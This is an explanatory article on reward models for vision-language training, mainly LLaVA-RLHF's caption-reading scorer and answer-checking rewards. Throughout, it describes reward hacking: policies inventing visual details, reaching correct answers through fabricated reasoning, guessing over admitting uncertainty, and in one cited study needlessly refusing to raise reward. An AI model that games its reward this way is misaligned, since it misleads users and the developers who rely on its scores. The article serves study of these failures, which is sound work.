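# Reward models for vision-language systems that are given captions, answers or object labels when they score

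## Why a reward model can miss what is not in the picture

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Developers often finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring system reads the picture no better than the model does, it can give an answer a high score for a plausible detail that is not in the picture. One remedy is to give the scoring system written facts about the image, such as captions, a known answer or a list of objects, and withhold them from the model during training.

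Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) give an example of the error in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. A photo shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. When asked for the gender of the person riding it, LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, answered that the rider is a woman, and a version of LLaVA with better training data answered that the rider is a man. Both answers are fluent and fit the question, but they describe a rider who is not in the photo.

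### From demonstrations to a reward

Training of this kind has three stages, which developers of text-only chatbots worked out first under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can start to invent details at this stage. Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's roughly 150,000 training conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the pictures, and some of the text does not match the pictures. Sun and colleagues add that the people who write or label demonstration answers do not know what the model can make out in an image, so imitating those answers trains it to state things it can only guess.

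The next stage turns human judgement into a number. For an image *I* and a prompt *x*, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, and an annotator marks the better one. Sun and colleagues gathered 10,000 such preference pairs for about $3,000. They told annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any. A reward model *r* then learns to score the preferred answer, *y*⁺, above the rejected one, *y*⁻, by minimising a pairwise loss:

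$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y^{+}) - r(I,x,y^{-})\big)\right]$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers *y*⁺. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong answer scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31. Because the loss depends only on this difference, the reward model learns whatever separates winners from losers in its training pairs, whether or not that is something in the image.

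In the last stage a copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, π, the model that reinforcement learning changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pursues this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid I,x)\big)$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model drifts from its state before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's weight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Sun and colleagues used, limits the size of each update and compares an answer's reward with the reward a separate value model predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value model. Instead, it samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group.

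### Hallucination and reward hacking

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as content that seems plausible but contradicts the input or established world knowledge. A slightly different definition works better for scoring answers about pictures, where a hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not support. This includes the woman on the motorcycle, which contradicts the photo, and would also include a remark that the owner has gone into a shop, which the photo neither contradicts nor supports. The definition covers wrong colours, positions and surroundings as well as invented objects.

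Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write *r*\* for the quality developers want and r̃ for the score they can compute, and call the difference *r*\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Their definition of reward hacking is stricter, since it requires *r*\* to fall while r̃ rises. The motorcycle example can meet either definition, because if the reward model scores a confident "a man" above a correct "nobody is riding it", training will push the policy towards inventing a rider.

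Training on an imperfect reward can make a model's answers worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-VL, an open family of vision-language models. The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and the crudest reward scored only the form of the output and favoured refusal. With the two-billion-parameter model, this reward rose during training, but a much larger judge model rated the answers 0.98 points lower on average than before, on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6% of the outputs as reward hacking. The share was higher among answers whose reward had risen, which suggests that training was producing failures and not merely leaving old ones in place. These figures depend on a model as judge, and the most common hack was needless refusal. Inventing visual evidence was a separate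 and less common hack.

Yao and colleagues show a case in which the policy answers a question about a chart correctly and collects the reward, but cites details that are not in the chart. A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the picture at all. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a paper from October 2026, reports that with the images removed, Gemma-3 keeps about three quarters of its free-form accuracy on ordinary questions from one reinforcement-learning dataset, and InternVL3-9B keeps about half.

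### Shared blind spots

Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. Sun and colleagues start with the fine-tuned model, which can already handle images, and replace its next-token output layer with one that produces a single number. The reward model therefore starts with the same image encoder and language model as the policy, the model that writes the answers. If those networks represent a parked motorcycle and a ridden one in nearly the same way, the policy will tend to add a rider when it describes the parked one, and the reward model is unlikely to lower the score for that mistake.

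The preference pairs could correct this, but 10,000 pairs, each seen once, are little data for relearning vision. The reward model of Sun and colleagues agreed with the annotators on 65% of held-out pairs. That is close to the most such labels allow, since the annotators' own consistency was 69%, but the model still ranked about one pair in three incorrectly.

During training, the policy samples many answers and the reward model scores them. Hallucinations that the reward model detects lower an answer's score and become rarer. Those it misses go unpenalised, and they raise the score if they make the answer sound fuller or more assured. The hallucinations left after training will therefore tend to be the ones the reward model cannot detect. The KL penalty offers little protection, because it penalises drift from the starting model, and a hallucination that the starting model already favoured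 involves almost none.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sun and colleagues report that the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in preliminary runs, and they blame flaws in the model it started from, but they don't say how often this happened. The policy and the reward model also didn't always start from the same model. They trained their seven-billion-parameter policy against a reward model built from the thirteen-billion-parameter version, which had a larger language model and took higher-resolution images. These two shared a recipe and training data, but they were less closely related than two copies of the same model.

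*Helping or Herding?* (2023) offers support by analogy from text. It finds that reward models for summaries agree more when they come from the same pretraining run, and that when one of them is used to pick the best summary, the others from that run overrate that summary too. However, the paper compares reward models with each other, not a policy with its reward model.

For *VL-RewardBench*, a benchmark of vision-language judges, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for answer pairs that four small models all misjudged, checked the labels by hand, and tested 16 models on the remaining pairs. On the hallucination pairs, Phi-3.5-Vision chose correctly 22.4% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B 32.8%, both below the 50% expected by chance, although neither had taken part in the selection. If models erred independently, both would have done about as well on these pairs as on any others, so the models'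 failures must overlap. The benchmark's best-known contrast, error rates above 67% on whether an object exists or what it is against 41.8% on reasoning, deserves more caution because the reasoning pairs did not pass through the same filter. All the models date from 2024, and the scores are a poor guide to how often a current judge fails.

Overlapping errors can also arise when reward models judge answers by their wording, which a better image encoder would not fix. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs. When the test pairs came from the same set as the training pairs, hiding the images lowered average accuracy by only 2.8 points, from 91.4%. When they came from a different set, average accuracy was 68.1% even with the images. The reward models had learned to tell good answers from bad largely by their wording.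 In one set, the rejected answers were good answers with hallucinations inserted, and the insertions left traces in the text that a model could learn without using the image.

### Facts that only the scorer receives

A caption-free reward model computes *r*(*I*, *x*, *y*) from the image, the prompt and the response. The remedy adds a fourth input:

$$r(I,x,y)\;\;\longrightarrow\;\; r(I,x,y,c)$$

Here *c* is the privileged context, meaning facts about the image that only the scorer receives. The policy still writes its answer from *I* and *x* alone. For the motorcycle, *c* might be a caption such as "a motorcycle parked beside a road". The scorer can then compare two pieces of text, which is easier than detecting from pixels that a rider is absent and suits a model that already relies on wording. Sun and colleagues used captions this way to train LLaVA-RLHF, and called the method Fact-RLHF.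 However, the pairwise loss does not force a reward model to use *c*. If wording alone separates the training pairs, the model can ignore the caption as easily as the image. A caption that omits something real can also make a true answer look false.

The policy must not receive *c*, because users upload photos without captions. If *c* were in its input during training, the policy could most easily match *c* by copying it. The reward would rise without the policy getting any better at using the image, and the gain would disappear once the caption was removed. When only the scorer has *c*, it affects the policy only through the score for an answer the policy has already written. To score well on new photos, the policy then has to use some information from the photos themselves.

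Because of this separation, a scorer with accurate facts can reward the policy for a detail that the policy cannot make out, such as a number plate it guessed correctly. Frequent rewards of this kind would teach the policy to guess, much as imitation does in supervised fine-tuning. Whether guessing raises the policy's average reward depends on how heavily the scorer penalizes wrong guesses.

The idea of giving a model extra information only during training is older than vision-language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher could give a learning machine explanations and comments alongside its examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe training on triplets (*x*, *x*\*, *y*) instead of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x*\* is extra information that is unavailable at test time. In one of their examples,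 a program must classify biopsy images as cancer or not from the pixels, and *x*\* is the pathologist's written report, which is similar to a caption. They calculate that, in an idealised case, the right extra information could reduce the number of examples needed for a given accuracy from 100,000 to 320.

The idea entered reinforcement learning through robotics. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robot policies in a simulator. The policy, or actor, received camera images, while the critic, which estimates future reward, received the exact positions of the robot and the objects. Policies trained this way worked on a real robot without those positions. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) notes that the experiment was limited because the images showed practically the whole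 workspace, so the actor was missing very little. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) later proved that a critic can use any privileged signal that depends on the state of the environment without biasing the policy's updates. That guarantee does not extend to captions in a reward model. A critic estimates a reward the environment has already fixed, but *c* changes the reward itself, so a wrong caption gives the policy a wrong target.

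Developers have four ways to put *c* into the reward. A trained reward model can take it as input and learn from preference pairs how much weight to give it. A fixed rule can match the response against a known answer, so that "a man" loses points if the dataset's answer is "nobody". A language-model judge can grade how well the response agrees with a reference description. Finally, developers can turn *c* into a list of objects, from human labels or from a detector, and check each object the response mentions against that list. For the parked motorcycle, the list would contain no person, so the check would catch an invented rider but not a wrong colour for the fuel tank.

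## The reward model that reads captions in LLaVA-RLHF

LLaVA-RLHF gives a trained reward model facts about the image as extra text. Sun and colleagues chose this approach after an ordinary reward model missed hallucinations in their preliminary runs. Developers of text-only chatbots had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive, and saw no guarantee that more comparisons would make a reward model much better at judging answers about images. The photos in their training data already had human-written descriptions, so using them required no new annotation.

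### The preference pairs

Sun and colleagues used 98,000 of LLaVA's training conversations for supervised fine-tuning and held back another 60,000, using 10,000 for the preference pairs and 50,000 for reinforcement learning. For each preference pair, they kept a conversation up to its last question and had a model answer that question again, sampling with enough randomness to produce different answers. They name LLaVA as that model on the project page and specify the original seven-billion-parameter version in the paper's appendix, but in the main text they credit the fine-tuned model. If the appendix is right, the reward model was trained on the mistakes of a weaker model than the policy it later scored.

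The annotators were 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a five-question test. Sun and colleagues put the cost at $3,000 in their introduction and $5,000 in their appendix, where the figure includes trials. Half of the annotators labelled about 278 items or fewer, while one labelled 4,006. The reported average was about 540 items each, so that one worker supplied more than a quarter of all the annotations, and the reward model's standard for a better answer may depend a good deal on that worker's judgement.

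The annotators put honesty before helpfulness. They first chose the response with fewer hallucinations, and considered which was more helpful or less incorrect only to break ties. The instructions described honesty as giving accurate information and expressing uncertainty without misleading the user.

Three worked examples showed the annotators how to apply this. In one, two answers about a beginner skier are both true to the photo, and the more helpful one wins. In another, about a crowded street, an answer with one error, an umbrella that nobody is holding, beats an answer with two. The third asks how a cat benefits from the place where it is sleeping. Only the first answer wrongly puts the cat's front paws under its chest, when they are in front of it. The explanation correctly favours the second answer, but the label above it names the first as having fewer hallucinations. The mistake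 may be only in the published version, since the paper's overview figure uses the same cat and marks the right answer as better. If the annotators saw the wrong label, one of their three examples contradicted the rule.

Annotators could rank honesty strictly above helpfulness, but the reward model combines both in one score, and nothing in the pairwise loss preserves that order. A response with one small error and plenty of useful detail can outscore a short, correct response if the model gives enough weight to detail. Sun and colleagues considered adding a separate reward model for honesty, similar to the approach used for Meta's Llama 2, but left it for future work.

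### From a chatbot to a scorer

The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA, except at the output. The CLIP image encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a linear layer converts these into the form that the language model, Vicuna, uses for words. Vicuna then processes them together with the text. The output layer reduces the vector that Vicuna computes at the last token to a single number, the score. That vector can draw on everything earlier in the input, so the score can depend on how the image, the text and the response relate to each other.

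Sun and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-SFT+, their fine-tuned model. According to the project page, they trained only a LoRA module on top of it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a network's existing weights unchanged and trains small matrices that adjust their effect. They trained the reward model for only one pass through the preference pairs, to avoid overfitting, and held out 500 pairs to decide when to stop.

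The change that makes this a caption-reading reward model is in the input, as the table shows.

| Position in the input | Caption-free reward model | Fact-RLHF reward model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Image | Image |
| Second | User's prompt | Five COCO captions or three A-OKVQA rationales |
| Third | Response | User's prompt |
| Fourth | – | Response |
| Output | One score | One score |

COCO is a large collection of everyday photos, each with five short captions by different people. LLaVA's conversations are about COCO photos, so Sun and colleagues could look up each photo's captions and join them into one block of text. A-OKVQA is a dataset of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge as well as a look at the photo. Each question comes with three rationales, in which people explain why the answer is correct.

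The order of the input matters because Vicuna processes text from left to right. The facts come before the response, so Vicuna can relate each word of the response to them. If a caption mentions a white cat and the response mentions a black one, the conflict can affect the vectors from the word "black" onwards, including the last vector, which determines the score.

### Why the facts are needed twice

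Sun and colleagues supply the captions both when they train the reward model and when it scores the policy's answers. Leaving them out at either stage would cause a problem. A reward model trained without captions would not have learned to give a lower score when a response conflicts with a caption. Vicuna is a capable language model and could probably make some sense of captions added later, but the extra text might shift scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

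Giving the reward model captions during training but not when it scores could be worse than the reverse. Comparing a response with captions is often easier than inspecting the image, so the model might learn to find errors that way. Without the captions, it might then be worse at using the image than a model that had never had them.

The pairwise loss also affects what the reward model can learn from the captions. Both responses in a pair come with the same image, prompt and captions. Suppose the score were a sum of two parts, *f*(*y*) for the response and *g*(*c*) for the captions. Then the difference that enters the loss would be

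$$\big[f(y^{+})+g(c)\big]-\big[f(y^{-})+g(c)\big]=f(y^{+})-f(y^{-})$$

and the captions would drop out. The reward model gains nothing by learning that photos with certain captions deserve high scores. Captions can reduce the loss only when they change how one response compares with the other, as they do when they contradict one response and agree with the other.

The facts given to the reward model in training don't fully match those it is given when scoring. The preference pairs come from LLaVA conversations, for which the facts are captions. Sun and colleagues use rationales only for A-OKVQA questions, which enter at the reinforcement-learning stage. On this description, the reward model first receives rationales when it is scoring the policy. Unlike a caption, a rationale supports one answer to one question and may state that answer outright. Comparing a response with a rationale may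 be easy for a language model, but the preference pairs contained no examples of it.

### Reinforcement learning with captions in the scorer

The prompts for reinforcement learning come from the 50,000 LLaVA conversations held back earlier, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, another dataset of questions about photos. Sun and colleagues kept only the first question from each LLaVA conversation. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, and its answers can contain hallucinations. If the prompt included those answers, the policy would have to continue from false statements. The reward model, by contrast, was trained to compare answers to the last question of a conversation.

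Sun and colleagues trained two policies, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The reward model took images of 336 × 336 pixels, while the smaller policy took images of 256 × 256. They initialized PPO's value model from the 13-billion-parameter reward model, so it was the same size. Using LoRA throughout let them fit the policy, the reward model, the value model and the original policy on one GPU.

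Training made four passes through the prompts, in about 500 PPO steps with 512 responses each. The reward model scored roughly 250,000 responses after being trained on fewer than 10,000 comparisons. The KL penalty had a constant weight of 0.1, and the learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ before declining. The full reward also included rule-based terms for known answers and length.

Two other PPO settings determine how the score affects individual words. γ sets how much later rewards are discounted, and λ sets how heavily PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. Sun and colleagues set both to 1. Leaving aside the KL penalty, each token's credit is then the score of the whole response minus the value model's prediction at that point. A false word in a good description lowers the score for the whole description, which also reduces the credit for the accurate words around it. Over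 many samples this averages out, because the accurate words also appear in responses without the error. The captions can make the overall score more accurate, but the policy still gets no indication of which word was wrong.

### The sign for Javier's Tacos

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a drawing of a photo of a restaurant sign. The captions read "Javier's Tacos – Mexican Fast Food – Open 24 hours". The policy receives only the photo and a question asking what is in it. It cannot read the sign clearly and answers "American Fast Food". The reward model, which has the captions, scores this answer 0.0 because it contradicts them.

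A reward model without captions would have to read the sign in the image. If it could not, it would have no basis for scoring "American fast food" above or below "Mexican fast food", since both are plausible answers. The captions reduce the task to detecting that "American" conflicts with "Mexican", which a language model can do from the text alone.

Captions also affect whether guessing scores higher than admitting uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer scores 2 and an admission that the sign is unclear scores 1. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two cuisines also gives a wrong guess 2, so guessing always scores higher. If captions lower the score for a wrong guess to −2, a policy that guesses correctly with probability *p* scores 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is above 0.75.

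Even when the reward model reads captions, the policy still has an incentive to guess if it is fairly confident. Under the annotators' instructions, a correct answer ranks above an honest admission of not knowing, because both are free of hallucinations and the correct answer is more helpful. How much guessing declines depends on how far apart the reward model scores a correct answer, an admission and a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues do not report these gaps.

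The example is an illustration, not a record from training. The score of 0.0 has no special meaning because the pairwise loss determines only the differences between scores. The captions are also unusually helpful because they copy out the sign, including the opening hours. Someone describing the photo in one sentence might mention only a sign outside a restaurant, and the reward model would then have to read the sign from the image.

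### Which judgements the captions change

A response usually makes several claims about a photo, and the captions can confirm or refute only some of them. If a caption mentions the subject of a claim, such as the type of food on the sign, the reward model can compare the claim with the caption text. Otherwise it has to rely on the image and on how plausible the response sounds, as a caption-free model does. It mixes both kinds of judgement in a single score for the whole response.

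In the cat example from the annotators' instructions, the choice between the two answers depends on where the cat's paws are. A caption might describe a white cat on a black couch, but few captions would mention the position of its paws. The annotators could see the paws and choose accordingly. The reward model has to learn that preference from the image, or else it will learn some irrelevant difference in wording between the two answers.

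Two answers from the finished LLaVA-RLHF model fit this division, although the answers alone don't prove what caused them. The first is about the rider of the parked motorcycle. The earlier models named a gender, but LLaVA-RLHF replies that the image does not provide enough information and shows only a motorcycle parked at the side of the road. A scorer given a caption that mentioned a parked motorcycle would have good reason to prefer this reply. However, LLaVA-RLHF then discusses whether "the rider" could be a man, a woman or non-binary, and never says plainly that nobody is riding.

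The other answer is about a photo with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". When asked where it was taken, the untuned LLaVA says at an airport. LLaVA-RLHF places it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and adds that a large sign gives the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present this as an example of greater helpfulness. However, their reference answer cites only the slogan, which names the city, and Houston has more than one airport. The airport's name looks like a guess, and a scorer could not detect that from a caption about travellers with luggage. It could even reward the longer answer because the luggage and setting match the caption.

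The training questions may make captions look more useful than they would be elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote the questions from captions and object positions, so they are likely to concern things the captions mention, which gives a reward model that reads captions an advantage. Users who can see their own photos may ask about a label in the background or the state of a tyre, and captions would answer fewer of those questions. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the captions contained the information needed to judge a response.

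### How accurate the reward model is

Sun and colleagues measured the reward model's 65% accuracy on only 500 held-out pairs, so chance can move the figure by about four points in either direction. They also used the same pairs to decide when to stop training, so the figure may be slightly too high.

Sun and colleagues compare this figure with the 69% agreement among annotators, but 69% is not necessarily the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. That limit depends on why the annotators disagreed. If they disagreed only on pairs where neither response was better, and chose at random there, even a perfect judge would match just 69% of the labels. If instead every pair has a better response and each annotator misses it equally often, 69% agreement implies that each annotator is right about 81% of the time, since 0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69. A perfect judge would then match 81% of the labels,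 well above what the reward model achieved. The truth probably lies between these cases, so the reward model may have had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

A more serious gap is that neither the paper nor the project page reports the accuracy of a reward model trained on the same 10,000 pairs without captions, so there is no baseline for the 65%. Sun and colleagues therefore have not shown that the captions made the reward model more accurate at ranking responses. They compare the two methods by the policies each produced, which the rule-based reward terms also affected.

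Sun and colleagues could test directly whether the captions help by training two reward models of the same size on the same pairs, one with captions and one without, and reporting both accuracies. They could also give the model trained with captions the captions from a different photo. If its accuracy barely changed, it would not be using the captions. Similarly, the reward models that Li, Wen and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when the images were removed. Splitting the pairs by whether a caption mentions the disputed detail would show whether any gain comes from comparing the response with the caption.

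Accuracy on these pairs would not measure how well the reward model scores the responses that matter most for reward hacking, which come from a policy trained against it. The held-out responses come from a model before reinforcement learning. Two reward models could be equally accurate on them and still differ greatly in how easily a policy can exploit them. Captions might help more late in training if the policy increasingly invents details that contradict them, or less if it increasingly adds details they do not mention. Testing this would require human labels on responses sampled late in training.

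### The reward model as a data filter

Sun and colleagues also tried using the reward model without reinforcement learning, to filter LLaVA's training data. If it could recognise hallucinations, it might remove bad examples, and a model fine-tuned on the rest might hallucinate less. In preliminary tests, they filtered out 70%, 50% and 30% of the data, then fine-tuned a LLaVA model on what remained.

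The resulting models scored 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, which has GPT-4 rate answers to about 90 questions relative to those of text-only GPT-4. The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 81.0 with no filtering. Differences of less than one point on so few questions are weak evidence of improvement. Scores stayed largely the same on MMHal-Bench, the 96-question hallucination test that Sun and colleagues built; on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a photo; and on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

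Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, filtering provides no negative feedback. Fine-tuning never gives a low score to the model's own hallucinations, such as the answer "American fast food", whereas reinforcement learning does. Second, the reward model may be too weak for the task, especially compared with the much more capable models that other developers had used as judges.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 had the captions when it wrote the answers, so most of them should agree with the captions even where they are wrong about the photo. For example, if a caption mentions a cat on a couch and GPT-4 adds that the cat is asleep when its eyes are open, the caption doesn't help the reward model catch the error. A filter that compares answers with captions will therefore tend to miss the errors GPT-4 made because it could not see the photo. In reinforcement learning, by contrast,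 the policy writes its answers from the photo without the captions, so its answers can contradict them.

The trial cannot separate these explanations. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the reward model chose better examples than a random filter, or how many of the removed answers contained hallucinations. Scores held steady even with 70% of the data removed, so much of the data may have been redundant. If so, even an accurate filter might have made little difference.

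## Rewards computed from known answers

A dataset's answer to a question is much shorter than a caption, and a program can check a response against it without a trained model. Sun and colleagues added a fixed rule for this check to Fact-RLHF's learned score, along with rules about length and completeness. Since 2025, developers have often dropped the learned score and rewarded models for matching the known answer.

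### The rule-based terms in Fact-RLHF

| Term | Points | What the rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or irrelevant one | The dataset's answer |
| Completeness | −8 for an incomplete response | The response alone |
| Length, general question | −10 × tokens/896 | Token count and question type |
| Length, detailed description | −40 × tokens/896 | Token count and question type |
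| Length, complex reasoning | +2.5 × tokens/896 | Token count and question type |

The maximum response length is 896 tokens. Sun and colleagues added the length term because models often become wordier under RLHF, and wordier vision-language models tend to hallucinate more. They don't explain why the term rewards length for complex reasoning, though a chain of reasoning may need more tokens. The −8 penalty for incomplete responses limits that bonus. If "incomplete" means that a response hit the limit before it ended, a reasoning answer just under 896 tokens gains almost 2.5 points, while one cut off at the limit loses 5.5 overall.

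A 300-token response loses 3.35 points on a general question and 13.4 on a detailed description. Each token of description loses about 0.045 points, so the 2 points for a correct answer would offset about 45 tokens of description, compared with about 179 tokens on a general question. Description prompts have no known answer, so no single response can gain those 2 points and lose points at the description rate, but the comparison shows how strongly training favours short descriptions. If the learned score enters the sum at its original scale, the reward model would have to score a description 4.46 points higher to offset 100 extra tokens. With a gap that large, the logistic function gives a 99% chance of an annotator choosing the longer description.

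Only the correctness term uses a fact about the image. Two 300-token descriptions of the parked motorcycle, one accurate and one with an invented rider, both lose 13.4 points for length. A shorter description has less room for hallucination, but it also leaves out more of the photo. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench, so a higher score there may come partly from giving less information.

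The correctness term also applies to less than a third of the prompts, because the LLaVA prompts have no known answers. For those prompts, any facts have to come from the captions.

Where the correctness term applies, it encourages guessing, however low the odds of being right. A response that admits the photo is unclear presumably counts as irrelevant and earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess earns an average of 1 point on a yes/no question and 0.5 on a question with four options. The learned score may still be higher for the admission than for the guess.

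### When the known answer is the whole reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as an answer checker, in place of a learned reward model. *Same Reward, Different Skills* uses a typical version, in which *y* is the response and *a* is the known answer:

$$r(y,a)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer in } y \text{ matches } a\}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ has the required format}\}$$

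Here the known answer *a* is the privileged context, and neither the image nor the reasoning before the answer affects the correctness half of the reward. The policy therefore cannot raise its score by exploiting errors in how the scorer reads images, or by sounding confident. However, the scorer also cannot check any other statement about the image.

The known answer can be a box on an image instead of a word or a number. In *VLM-R1* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues trained a model to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. The reward was intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a box that is slightly off earns partial credit.

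GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of five responses are correct and all five have the right format, each correct response receives an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If one correct response read the picture properly and the other invented the details it needed, both still receive +1.22, so training makes both kinds of reasoning more likely.

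### Correct answers with invented evidence

In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe this as a loss of information. A checker gives the same score to a valid argument and a fabricated one, so training does not favour the valid argument when the fabricated one is easier to produce. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of reasoning that describes things absent from the image and still reaches the correct answer. It also shows a model describing the image accurately but reaching a wrong answer through faulty reasoning. An answer-matching reward scores the first case higher than the second.

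How often this happens depends partly on how easy the answer is to hit by chance. Let *s* be the probability of sound reasoning, and *g* the probability that faulty reasoning lands on the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the share of rewarded responses with faulty reasoning is

$$\frac{g(1-s)}{s+g(1-s)}$$

If *s* is 0.4 and the model guesses among four options, 27% of rewarded responses rest on faulty reasoning. If the model has to write out the answer and a guess is right 1% of the time, the share falls to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a difference in the expected direction in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*. Training on the geometry dataset Geometry3K raised accuracy by 5.6 points when the questions were multiple-choice and by 12.0 points when they were open-ended.

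Their remedy, which uses no extra facts, cuts a response off partway, adds noise to the image and has the model finish the response several times. The reward includes a bonus when the endings agree, on the assumption that faulty reasoning leads to more varied answers. Average accuracy rose by 7.7 points with one training algorithm but only 0.9 with GRPO. Agreement is also a poor way to detect systematic misreadings. A model that reads a 40° angle as 50° every time will give consistent endings, and if that error leads to the right option, the model receives both the bonus and the answer reward.

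A model can also improve its answers without learning anything from the training images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports GRPO runs on Geometry3K in which a gray canvas replaced every training image. When tested with real images, the three-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points of accuracy, about half of the 23.8 points it gained when trained on real images. The seven-billion-parameter model gained nearly four fifths as much as it did with real training images. The gains almost vanished when the models were tested without images.

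Two longer training runs with real images, of 400 steps each, gave mixed results. Accuracy on the geometry questions rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The point-reading test uses pairs of plots that have the same question but different correct answers. A pair counts as solved only if the model answers both correctly, so a model that ignores the image scores zero.

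*Same Reward, Different Skills* keeps the same kind of reward but changes the questions. One plot shows several labelled points, and the question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest. In a matching plot, that point has moved sideways, so the same question has a different answer. Training on such plots raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on denser plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a matched comparison after 30 steps, training on gray canvases instead gave essentially none of the gain.

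In one variant, adding a caption that answered the training question, with the images and the reward unchanged, cut the gain by nearly two thirds. This helps explain why developers withhold privileged context from the policy, though the result comes from synthetic plots with one short answer each. Questions that require the image keep the policy from earning much reward by guessing without it, but the checker still doesn't assess the reasoning.

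*Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR* (2026) reports a similar problem in video training, where reinforcement learning can itself induce shortcuts that bypass the visual evidence. Its test keeps the question and the original options, but makes the old answer wrong and adds "None of the above" as the right one. A model that relies on the answer usually associated with the wording will fail.

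### Perception questions with known answers

A more direct remedy is to collect known answers about the evidence as well as the conclusion. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this with PEARL, the method introduced in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. They first compared a model's errors on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, before and after GRPO training. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but errors in reading the picture hardly changed.

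For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about what the solver needs to see, with short answers that a program can check. Some questions are about a fact that appears in the image, such as a label or a count. Others require a one-step calculation, or work backwards from the known answer to a quantity the picture must contain. The policy answers the checklist five times without writing out any reasoning, and the share of correct answers is the perception score, *p*.

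PEARL uses *p* in three places. It trains the policy directly on the checklist, with a weight of 0.1 relative to the main problem. It skips the main problem if *p* is 0. Otherwise it scales each advantage from the main problem:

$$A \;\longrightarrow\; A\cdot\min(p,\,0.5)$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gate that halts learning from flawed perception, but it is very easy to pass. With four checklist questions and five attempts at each, only one of the policy's 20 answers has to be correct. The scaling limits this learning more, because with one correct answer *p* is 0.05 and the update shrinks to a twentieth. The multiplier stops rising at 0.5, so a policy that gets half the checklist wrong receives the same multiplier as one that gets everything right.

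PEARL also applies the same multiplier to every response to a problem. If one correct response describes the diagram accurately and another invents an angle, both advantages are scaled equally. The multiplier can reduce learning on pictures that the policy reads badly, but it can't single out the response with the invented evidence. The checklist answers also come from separate attempts, so the check would miss a failure described in *Faithful-MR1* (2026), in which a model perceives the evidence correctly and then contradicts it while reasoning.

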